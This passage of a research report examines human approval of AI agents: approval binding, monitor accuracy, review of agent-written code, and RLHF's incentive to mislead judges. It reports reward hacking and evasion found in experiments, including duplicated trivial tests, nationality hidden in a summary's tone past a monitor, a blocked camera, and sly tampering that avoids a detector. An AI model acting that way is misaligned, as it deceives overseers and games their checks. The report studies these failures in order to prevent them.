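A statement of the consequence, such as "Customers will be able to use expired discount codes," would have helped the colleague. The screen should put this before the command or the code, because many approvers will read no further. The ledger's consequence statement deliberately doesn't call an action a violation, so that the approver still has to judge it. The aquarium study lends some support to showing consequences, since people caught more errors when they checked the result against requirements than when they followed the agent's steps.

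### Binding an approval to an action

Even a perfect description doesn't protect the approver if the agent can do something else once it has permission. Binding the approval to a specific action prevents this, and European banks have had to do it for years. When a customer pays online, the bank often asks for an extra confirmation, for instance in its app. According to the European Banking Authority (EBA), EU payment law requires this confirmation to be linked to a specific amount and payee.

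The detailed rule, in *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, requires the bank to show the customer the amount and the payee. The code that authorizes the payment must be specific to both, and the bank may accept it only for that amount and payee. Changing either one invalidates the code. If a customer confirms €80 to a plumber and someone changes the payment to €800, the code no longer works.

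The rule also requires banks to protect the information the customer sees. Bybit's case shows why this is necessary. Its staff gave valid signatures for the transaction that went through, but their screens had shown them a different one. An approval is fully bound only if what the approver sees, what they authorize and what happens are all the same.

For an agent, the equivalent of a payment code would be an approval tied to one exact action, including the tool, the recipient and the contents of any file involved. The ledger's design ties approvals to actions in this way and checks again if the details change after the review. Business software that saves a snapshot of a suspended action and resumes from it does much the same.

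An agent's actions are harder to describe fully than payments. The amount and payee cover nearly everything a customer cares about in a transfer, but no two fields can cover a database change as well. The same command can have different effects depending on the files it uses, so an approval that covers only the command's wording doesn't fix what the command will do.

Strict binding would also require a new request whenever the agent adjusts anything, which would add to the approver's fatigue. The payment rule offers a compromise by letting a customer confirm a batch of payments with one code that is specific to the total and the list of payees. A company could similarly let an approver accept a group of actions within fixed limits, such as changes to three named files and no messages to outsiders. Anything beyond those limits would need new approval.

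The EU is replacing the law behind the payment rule. Berryman (2026) reports in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, voted 27 to 0 for the successor laws on October 29.

Binding ensures that the payment matches what the screen showed, but it doesn't make the decision to pay wise. A customer who has been talked into sending €800 to a fraudster can still authorize a perfectly bound payment. The customer therefore needs both binding and a good description of the payment.

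### Who checks the summary?

The approver then depends on the monitor's summary. A wrong summary from the monitor may mislead people even more than one from the agent, because the monitor is supposed to be independent. Bybit's signers trusted a screen from a company that specialized in secure approvals. In the aquarium study, green check marks made people more confident in wrong answers.

The monitor behind the ledger makes mistakes. In a test of 120 harmful actions, it flagged 107, missed seven and marked the other six as having too little evidence to judge. People reviewing the seven it missed would have seen a statement that left out the problem. In the study with human participants, however, the consequence statements were all correct, so the 24.2% figure applies only to approvers whose monitor is right. The researchers acknowledge that the next step is to show people wrong or incomplete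 summaries and measure how many they catch.

An approver who trusts no summary has to reconstruct the agent's work from raw logs, and hardly anyone will do that thirty times a day. In practice, an approver who doesn't use the monitor's summary will usually rely on the agent's. The monitor, like Anthropic's approval classifier, ignores the agent's account, and a company can measure the monitor's error rate on planted cases before relying on it.

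The ledger's links to the underlying record help most when an approver can check one in seconds. Li and colleagues' alerts made little difference in tasks where confirming a suspicion took real work. An approver is more likely to open the file about to go to the auditor than to trace its history through twelve steps. For a transfer the size of Bybit's, it would be reasonable to require someone to read a second display that doesn't depend on the first.

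The monitor can also block actions before anyone reads its summary. When the researchers let it do so, harmful effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks on one agent, and from 58 to 7 on another. Each agent also completed four fewer of 120 harmless tasks. Both agents ran on small, old models, and the researchers wrote the attacks, so a capable agent looking for gaps in the monitor could get more harmful actions past it. In these tests the monitor blocked anything it could not assess. The researchers suggest sending those cases to a person instead, with a note of what evidence is missing.

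## What does code review catch when an agent wrote the code?

Human approval should be most likely to work in code review, because someone reviewing a pull request can check the work much more thoroughly than someone answering an approval prompt. The reviewer can see every changed line, and can spend an hour reading the changes or run the code.

### What review is for

Code review began as a formal meeting in which programmers went through code together, under rules that Michael Fagan set out in 1976. On most teams now, a colleague reads the change alone and leaves comments on a web page. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) lists finding defects as one purpose of review, along with passing on knowledge, keeping a team aware of what is changing, and governance, which includes making sure that responsibility doesn't rest with the author alone.

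Bugs that make a program give wrong answers have never been most of what code reviewers find. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) cites an older study in which 75% of the defects reviewers found would have made the code harder to change later without breaking it now. Teams rely more on tests to find the defects that do break it.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can now meet every goal of review faster than people can. It would keep human reviewers for lasting design decisions, security-critical code in regulated systems, and changes that depend on requirements nobody has given an agent. The last exception is broad, because teams rarely write down everything they expect of their software, as with the online shop's discount check. The argument is also weaker for the goal of sharing knowledge, since an agent's review teaches the team nothing unless somebody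 reads it.

### Reviewers find what they are looking for

In an experiment that predates coding agents, reviewers found more security flaws when they were told to look for them. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) asked 150 developers to review a change with two security flaws: an error message that exposed sensitive information and an outdated method of protecting passwords. Of the 33 who got no special instructions, one (3%) found the first flaw and seven (21%) found the second. Of the 41 told to look for security problems, 46% found the first and 61% found the second.

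A security checklist gave no benefit beyond that instruction, even when the researchers tailored it to the flaws in the change. Many developers who missed the flaws without the instruction had been thinking about something else, such as readability. Three assumed that security was somebody else's job. Others didn't know that the password method was unsafe, and an instruction can't fix that lack of knowledge.

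The exact rates are old and come from volunteers reviewing one small change. But the instruction had a large effect, and agents now often write the descriptions that reviewers rely on to understand a change.

### What the agent puts in front of the reviewer

*The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli, 2026) compared the descriptions of 80,000 pull requests. Stating what kind of feedback the author wanted was the best predictor of whether reviewers engaged with a change and accepted it. This is a correlation, and careful authors may also write better code. Still, an agent that asks for comments on speed may draw reviewers' attention away from everything else, the reverse of the security instruction's effect.

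Agents differ in how they write descriptions, and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research linking those differences to how much people engage with a pull request and whether it gets merged. Reviewers also seem to notice some bad descriptions. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that projects are less likely to accept agents' pull requests, and slower to merge them, when the description doesn't match the change. A description like the shop's, which is accurate but leaves something out, would be harder to catch.

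The size of a change also affects what reviewers catch. Rahman and colleagues studied 330,343 pull requests and found that each additional file lowered the odds of any one file getting a comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, going from two files to 12 cuts the odds by about 60%. A study of the Chromium OS project, summarized in *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (2024), found that reviewers missed security defects more often when a change touched more directories. But in Rahman and colleagues' data, files were least likely to need a later bug fix when they came from changes of about ten files, so splitting work into very small changes may not be safer, perhaps because it gives reviewers too little context.

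GitHub lists changed files alphabetically, and reviewers tend to start at the top. In an experiment in *First Come First Served* (2022), developers had 64% lower odds of finding a defect in the last file than in the first. Most rejected the idea that a file's position had affected them. The effect on finished software looks much smaller. Rahman and colleagues found that 56.7% of files listed first later needed a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of those listed thirtieth. Because the order is alphabetical, an agent affects it whenever it names a new file, even unintentionally.

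There is less evidence on how earlier comments steer a reviewer. The closest is *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026), a study of a London financial software startup by its technical lead. One of the company's engineers had AI agents read each change and draft a review, then checked what they had found. Manji notes that a reviewer who works this way may share the agents' blind spots, because the agents decide what there is to check. A long comment thread isn't much reassurance either. In Rahman and colleagues' study, files with more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later, though difficult files probably attract both more comments and more bug fixes.

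### How many agent-written changes does a person review?

The largest public source on this question is AIDev, a dataset of more than 930,000 pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. Most researchers use a subset that ends in July 2025 and contains 33,596 pull requests from fairly popular projects. Duma and colleagues found no recorded review for 61% of this subset, counting both merged and unmerged pull requests. Only AI tools had reviewed another 23%, which leaves about 16% with a human reviewer.

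Reviewers were probably less careless about agents than those figures suggest. Within the same projects, by Duma and colleagues' counts, a person reviewed 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of people's. The low overall figure therefore seems to have more to do with which projects use agents than with whether an agent wrote the code. But in these projects, 26% of human reviewers' comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, compared with 2% of their comments on other people's work.

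*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) reports that projects merged 57.7% of the accepted agent pull requests in this subset within six minutes. Accepted requests in the subset that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours to merge.

More recent data looks better. Agarwal and colleagues followed 2,860 projects until February 2026. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By February, that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the roughly 14% for people's pull requests. The median time to merge an agent's change rose from about 20 minutes to between two and three hours, compared with about eight hours for a person's change.

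Where projects did skip human review, they seemed to choose by risk. They merged 25% of agents' bug fixes without it, but 69% of agents' test-related pull requests. Skipping review for tests is understandable because a new test can't break the live product, but a wrong test can hide a fault in every later change that relies on it.

Other studies suggest that human review is getting thinner. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people were reviewing a smaller share of changes in open-source AI research projects, and that their comments per thousand lines had fallen by about half since early 2024. The decline in reviews was smaller among projects that stayed active throughout. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*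 (2026) cites research that found automated reviews already outnumber human ones in projects that adopt agents.

These trends don't necessarily conflict, because more changes could be getting a human reviewer while each reviewer says less. Review of AI-generated code is evidently not always thin, since *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

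### A merge without a review may still have had a reader

GitHub records a review only when somebody submits one. A developer who asks an agent for a change may read all of it in an editor before the pull request exists, then merge the request seconds after it opens. Some agents, including Codex and Claude Code, open pull requests through that developer's account. Other people may read a change and leave no comment because they found nothing wrong. Six minutes is enough to read a two-line fix, though not a thousand-line one.

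It isn't clear who counts as a reviewer when an agent wrote the code. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, the pull request's author was the only person in the discussion for 40.1% of agents' changes, compared with 21.5% of people's. The developer who started the agent is an independent reviewer if the agent counts as the author, but is reviewing their own work if the agent counts as a tool. Agarwal and colleagues show that this choice alone decides whether independent review looks more or less common for agents' changes than for people's.

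The developer who requested the code is probably better at catching slips than its author would be, but worse than an independent reviewer. They didn't write the code, so they may notice an odd line, but they wrote the request and are waiting for the result. If the request was unclear, they may read the code with the same assumptions that made it unclear. If they are the only reader, nobody else on the team learns anything.

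A recorded approval can be just as ambiguous. Manji examined 263 merges at the startup in October 2026, all approved by an account other than the author's. In 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from Manji's account, and an agent had submitted it. Manji had made some of those decisions personally and left others to agents, without noting which. GitHub displayed all 71 as ordinary approvals by the technical lead. These approvals may have reflected real reviews, unlike the review verdicts that some agents invented in Transluce's logs, but nobody can now tell which did.

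### Thirty-six programmers and six hidden defects

Experiments can show what people catch when they definitely look at the code. In October 2026, Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. Two of the agent's six solutions were correct, two failed the automatic checks, and two had a defect that the checks missed. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Before submitting, participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, or question the agent.

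They found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate depended heavily on the task, but confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, hardly changed:

| Task | Silent defect | What would reveal it | Fixed | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Merged back-to-back classes too | One class starting exactly when another ends | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Dropped people from their second class | One person in two classes | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.08 |
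| Show each machine's current status | Kept the first reading, not the latest | Readings in the wrong order | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.00 |
| Put a waiting list in order | Kept the first request listed, not the earliest | An earlier request further down the list | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Kept "HIIT" and "hiit" separate | The same tag in different cases | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.83 |
| Add up members' charges | Ignored refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.50 |

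In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than accept the passing checks, such as running an example or inspecting the code. But in 23 of those cases the extra check was generic, like rerunning the example from the instructions or asking the agent to check its own work. Rerunning the class schedule won't show whether it handles back-to-back classes correctly if none of the examples includes them.

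Participants produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases. They overlooked what it meant in five and failed to fix the problem in another four. So most of the failures happened earlier, when participants didn't think of the right thing to test.

Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where a defect survived, so asking reviewers how sure they were would have missed most of the bad approvals. Time spent was a better sign. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they didn't, although fixing a defect itself takes time. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of defects and beginners fixed 17%, but those groups had only seven and six people.

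Participants improved after seeing how their first three solutions had done. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half and 51% in the second. They tested more relevant things and understood the results better, but did not check more often. A visible failure may also help, though perhaps only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. This is weak evidence, because those 11 cases came from six people.

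The 39% miss rate is specific to these tasks. The participants were handing in an agent's work, not reviewing a colleague's pull request, and several said the stakes felt low. However, each solution was a single short function, and a third of them had a silent defect. Reviewers on a real project know their own code better, but they have much more to read and usually less reason to expect a problem.

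### Plans and passing tests as shortcuts

Experienced developers also look for ways to avoid reading everything. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Microsoft researchers Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at least weekly. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started, by setting limits and working out a plan with it. They rarely watched it work. Afterward, they relied on four habits.

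One developer treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, reading the plan but not the steps and explaining, "I don't care what it does in between." The agent may not have followed its plan, but relying on the plan is tempting because it is easier to check than code.

Many developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One always asked the agent to run the tests and show the results, because these were easier to review than the code. Several recognized that this works only if the tests are good. One argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to look at the code.

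The other two habits were skimming the agent's output for anything odd and trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas. One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit".

Dhanorkar and colleagues reasonably regard these habits as necessary adaptations, since nobody can follow everything an agent does. Developers also said they had to review the code again after every correction, because the agent might have changed something else. One developer took no shortcuts and approved every line individually, because colleagues depended on knowing exactly how the code worked. The interviews can't show how common each habit is. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the researchers' own company, most gave their agents small tasks, and the interviews took place in mid-2025.

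### One author for the code, the tests and the summary

Suppose the online shop asks an agent to write a program that calculates each customer's monthly balance by adding purchases, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancelled orders. The agent mistakes refunds for a kind of cancellation, as in the charges task above, so its program ignores both. A customer who spends €80 and gets €30 back should have a balance of €50, but the program gives €80.

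The agent then writes the tests on the same assumption, that refunds don't count, so its test for this customer expects €80, and the program passes. The agent's summary reads, "Adds up purchases and leaves out refunds and cancelled orders. All 14 tests pass." The summary is accurate, and a reviewer who compares it with the code and the tests will find that all three agree. To find the mistake, the reviewer has to compare them with the shop's original request or with a real customer's account.

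More tests of the same kind wouldn't help. Suppose agents misread one requirement in 20, and tests written by someone who read the requirement separately would catch four in five of those errors. About one in 100 of the changes that passed would then be wrong. Tests based on the agent's misreading would catch none of the errors, so one in 20 changes would still be wrong, whether there were 14 tests or 400.

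The same package could hide other errors:

| Error | Why the package looks sound | Independent test |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds don't reduce the balance | The agent's tests expect the wrong total | A purchase and an equal refund must leave zero |
| An old record replaces a newer one | The agent's examples are all in date order | Shuffling the records must not change any balance |
| A purchase at midnight counts in two months | No example falls exactly between months | Two monthly totals must add up to the total for both months |
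| The change removes the discount check | The agent removed the test for it too | The tests from before the change must still pass, unless someone approved the difference |
| The program works only some of the time | The summary reports one successful run | Repeated runs must give the same result |
| Real orders are messier than the examples | The agent invented the examples | Last month's balances must match the accounts department's |

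None of these tests requires the reviewer to read the agent's code, but someone other than the agent has to supply the right answer. The two engineers at Manji's startup similarly said that review mattered when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data or boundary values. One of them ran a test five times and saw it fail three times, although the automatic checks had passed. Both said that reading the change on its own, or confirming what the checks already showed, added little.

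The developer who would never look at the code is therefore partly right. Good independent tests can replace a lot of reading, but only for behavior that someone thought to specify. The shop would have caught the missing discount check only if an earlier test covered it. Tests also usually won't reveal that an error message exposes sensitive information or that nobody will be able to maintain the code.

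The shop could ask a second agent to write the tests from the request, without seeing the first agent's code. This would catch a careless misreading, but both agents might misread an ambiguous request in the same way. It would be safer for the person who asked for the program to work out a few customers' balances by hand before opening the pull request, while they still have their own idea of the right answer.

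## Does training on human approval teach models to win approval they have not earned?

A reviewer who works out a few customers' balances by hand may keep the shop from using one faulty program. If a developer also uses the reviewer's verdict to train the agent, a mistaken approval makes the agent more likely to produce similar work in the future.

Developers train many language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes behavior that earned a high score more likely. The scores come from people who rate or compare the model's outputs. People can't rate millions of outputs, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict their ratings, and then train the first model to earn high predicted ratings. Approvals at a gate could also serve as ratings, including careless ones from tired users.

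### From action to reward

In this kind of training, the agent at the online shop changes the checkout code, a colleague judges the change using the agent's description and test results, and the colleague's approval becomes a reward. Because the agent supplies much of the evidence, it can earn more approval by making the evidence look better as well as by writing better code. If the colleague could see every effect of the change, only better code would earn more approval.

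Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets half of them right. Its judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, for a total of 65 approvals. If the model gets ten more answers right, the total rises to 70. It also rises to 70 if the model gets no more answers right but the judge accepts 50% of the wrong ones. The reward is the same in both cases, so training strengthens whichever change the model finds first.

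As with the agents that skipped reviews out of haste, the model doesn't need any intent to deceive.

Human ratings can also be unreliable before a model influences them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two sets of ratings used for RLHF. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful. The inconsistent answers leaned in one direction, so collecting more of them would not average out the error.

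### Approval rose, but accuracy barely did

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens with real evaluators. One small model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Another small model wrote programs. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

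The researchers trained the reading model twice, each time with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences between chatbot answers.

| | Reading, specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
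| Change in overall approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' overall error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |

Training made the models barely more accurate, but people accepted their wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often on reading questions and 18 points more often on programming. With the task-specific reward, evaluators of the trained reading model did worse than chance. On programming, evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not trying less hard.

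The reading model had learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model had learned to pass the tests that people tend to write. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing each problem's two simplest tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set. The trained model's program was also harder to read, which made the evaluators rely more on their own tests.

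When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the imperfect score, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the models to mislead people.

They also tested a detector that checks a model's internal activity for signs of deception. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on the models trained with RLHF. A monitor built to detect deliberate deception may therefore miss a model that has only learned what people accept.

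### The model could not see most of the story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on this experiment and found serious problems in its code. During training, the code cut off the reading passages so early that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model received no passage at all, only the question, the two possible answers and the argument. Because the reading model usually could not determine the right answer and the reward model could not check it, training could reward almost nothing except a more persuasive argument.

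Chandna and colleagues reran the reading experiment that used general preferences. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. It had fallen in the original setup, so the missing text may not fully explain that decline.

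The original researchers told the critics that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators can't check everything either. That is reasonable to study, but the 2024 paper didn't mention this choice and presented its setup as standard practice. The critics are right that the experiment provides little evidence about how often well-run RLHF teaches a model to mislead people.

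Despite the critique, the human results still show that people accepted more wrong answers from those particular models. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. They found that the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the programming problems and limited the length of the answers, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has happened in production systems that learned from users' feedback. They doubt only that the experiment shows how strongly this incentive affects training on hired annotators' ratings.

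Together, the two studies support the narrower conclusion that training is most likely to teach a model to win unearned approval when the model can't easily do the task and the judge can't tell whether the model has succeeded. Both conditions can hold at an approval gate. A colleague who reads only the agent's description of a change is in much the same position as a reward model that never sees the story.

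These experiments used small models that are now old, so neither gives a rate for current agents. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) argues that RLHF can also strengthen an unwanted bias through approval that is partly deserved, if the bias tends to appear in a model's better answers. For example, if the best-written answers also promote a certain brand, raters who choose the best writing will reward the promotion too. According to the paper, this requires neither tampering with the training data nor a model that detects it is in training.

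### Judging an action the agent did not take

A judge with better evidence is harder to mislead, but an agent may also be able to change how readily the judge approves. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction. The assistant might learn to make the user easier to please, or more inclined to give high ratings, instead of becoming more useful.

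Their solution, decoupled approval, separates the action the agent takes from the action the supervisor judges. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, the probabilities with which it chooses what to do. It carries out the first and asks the supervisor to judge the second. Training uses only that judgment.

Suppose an agent can act honestly, which is worth 1, or tamper with its feedback, which is worth 0. Carrying out the tampering action adds 10 to whatever judgment the supervisor reports. The agent currently chooses each action half the time. The reported judgments are:

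| Action judged | Agent acts honestly | Agent tampers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| Tampering | 0 | 10 | 5 |

In ordinary training, the supervisor always judges the action the agent has just taken. That leaves only two of the four combinations, which score 1 for honesty and 10 for tampering, so training favors tampering. Decoupled training uses all four combinations, and honesty then averages 6 and tampering 5, so training favors honesty.

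If the agent tampers with probability p, the two actions' average scores are 1 + 10p and 10p. Tampering inflates both equally, so the gap between them is always 1.

The proof works in the same way. Let a be the action the agent takes, k the action the supervisor judges, δ(k) the supervisor's true approval of k, and c(a) the distortion that taking a causes. A common training method, policy gradient, multiplies the reported judgment by ∇log π(k), the direction in which to adjust the model to make k more likely. Because the agent draws a and k independently, the average adjustment splits into two parts:

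**E[(δ(k) + c(a)) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c(a)] × E[∇log π(k)]**

The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1. Making one action more likely therefore makes the others less likely, and these effects cancel on average. This leaves the adjustment the agent would have received without tampering.

This requires the distortion to be the same amount for every action the supervisor judges. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real situations. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the supervisor's opinion of those same actions.

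Suppose tampering adds 10 only to the approval scores given to tampering. If the agent already tampers with probability p, honesty averages 1 and tampering averages 10p, so training favors tampering when p is above 10% and honesty when it is below. This fits the researchers' suggestion that the method may keep working if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough.

An approval gate already provides some of this protection. The supervisor judges each action before the agent carries it out, so that action can't affect the judgment, although the agent's earlier actions still can. Uesato and colleagues describe such a scheme but consider it impractical for training, because the agent would have to wait for an answer at every step. Decoupled approval lets the supervisor answer later, but the judgment is harder because the supervisor has to imagine the results of an action nobody took.

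#### An agent that could move its own score

The researchers tested the idea in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The simulation stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push or throw. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent received ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

They tried approval with two learning algorithms, so two of the rows contain two results:

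| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards plus a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% and 26% | 13.4 and 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% and 12% | 13.7 and 11.9 |
| Rewards the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent whose rewards were safe from tampering could gain nothing by moving the blocks, so 6% is a reasonable baseline. One of the decoupled agents matched it. But most of the improvement over ordinary rewards came from using approval, even without decoupling. The approval signal already accounted for an action's long-term effects, so the researchers trained these agents on the next judgment alone. This gave the agents no incentive to set up chances to tamper later, though without decoupling they still tampered when they came across a chance.

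The penalty for detected tampering failed, even though the detector had caught every case of tampering by a different agent. When the researchers used the detector in training, the new agent eventually learned to spin between the two blocks and move each one a little at a time. It tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes. A developer might do better to use such a detector only to decide whether to release a model, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade it.

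The experiment is less informative about human judges because a program with accurate knowledge of the task supplied the approval, and no description could fool it.

### Rewarding a step before its results are known

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", developed the short-sighted part of this approach further. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives early actions credit for later rewards. If an agent sends its request to a lenient colleague and wins approval an hour later, training strengthens the choice of colleague. If it tires a reviewer with thirty harmless requests and then wins approval for a harmful one, training strengthens that behavior too.

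MONA removes that credit. It scores each step using two things:

**score for a step = its immediate reward + an overseer's estimate of how much it will help later**

The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the step leads to. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. Choosing the lenient colleague would earn a high score only if the overseer thought it was a good way to get the code reviewed.

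Farquhar and colleagues define reward hacking as behavior that earns a high reward in a way the designer would not want. It is multi-step when at least two of the steps are needed to earn the reward. They compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings.

#### Ten copies of the same test

In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program that had to pass them. A model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. This gave the agent a reason to deliberately write tests that its own faulty program would pass, as the shop's agent had done through a misunderstanding.

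After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the agent was earning high reward for programs that did badly on independent tests. When asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and a program that passed by returning the list unchanged. The agent trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. Its measured reward was lower, but it wrote better programs.

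The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve, which makes the setting less natural. But the result held across ten runs of each method.

#### A nationality hidden in the tone

In the second setting, the model summarized loan applications, and a monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality. The model then accepted or rejected each application after reading only its own summary. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the "right" decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A right decision scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4 (0.7 − 0.3).

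The agent with ordinary training scored higher than that, although the monitor found almost nothing wrong with its summaries. It had learned to describe applicants of one nationality more negatively and then to use that tone in deciding on their applications. When the researchers switched the nationality on otherwise identical applications, its performance fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and switching the nationality did not affect its performance.

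Each summary could pass as a fair account of the application, like the shop agent's description of the faster checkout page. The monitor doesn't seem to have caused the concealment, because in one run the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information in the tone. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

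#### A blocked camera

The third setting was a small grid where an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, but an agent could cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original data that agents with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time, while those trained with MONA never did and completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training with an agent that always cheated, and it learned to stop.

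### What MONA costs

An agent trained with MONA doesn't learn good strategies whose value its overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, partly through a move that experts first took for a blunder. An overseer would probably have given that move a low score, so it would have been hard to teach with MONA.

The size of the loss depends on the overseer. The researchers prove that if the overseer has perfect foresight, MONA finds the best possible strategy. If the overseer instead estimates how well an expert would do after each step, MONA does at least as well as that expert. In the test-writing task, MONA lost no real quality, because the extra reward from ordinary training came from cheating.

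The estimate must also stay independent of results. In a variation on the loan task, the researchers scored each summary by whether a separate, unchanging model made the "right" decision after reading it. The agent learned to influence that model through the tone of its summaries, and nationality again affected decisions. A company would make the same mistake if it scored an agent's requests by whether the reviewer later approved them.

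Giving overseers more expertise doesn't necessarily solve this. Farquhar and colleagues describe an overseer who asks a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes, how much reward a loan summary will earn. Traders who spotted the hidden nationality would correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why it worked.

In practice, someone would have to train a model to supply most of the estimates. Heath tried this in the camera game. The best version never cheated but completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that can barely push a box has little chance to cheat. The agent also trained for about 1,500 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most versions only once. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or brought the cheating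 back.

Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, when they thought developers could still notice and correct most reward hacking. They made an exception for cases where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable and the monitor might miss some. They compared training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the most resistant bacteria alive.

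### When the judge is simply fooled

Neither decoupled training nor MONA helps if the action being judged misleads the judge. Suppose the shop's agent can describe its change in full or leave out the discount check. The full description deserves a score of 1 and the incomplete one deserves 0, but the colleague can't see the omission and gives the incomplete one 3. Decoupled training compares 1 with 3 and teaches the agent to leave things out. MONA does the same, because the colleague's estimate of the change's future value is wrong from the start.

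Uesato and colleagues say they assume accurate approval, and Farquhar and colleagues prove only that MONA removes the incentive to influence later states and rewards. An agent can still earn reward by making a human rater think that its current action will turn out well. MONA therefore can't prevent sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, because a single flattering answer can earn the reward. In the programming task, it also wouldn't stop an agent from writing a program that just looks up the expected answer to each test.

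MONA could weaken an agent's incentive to choose a lenient approver or wear one down, because both tactics take several steps to work. It would do little to stop an agent from including misleading evidence in a single request.

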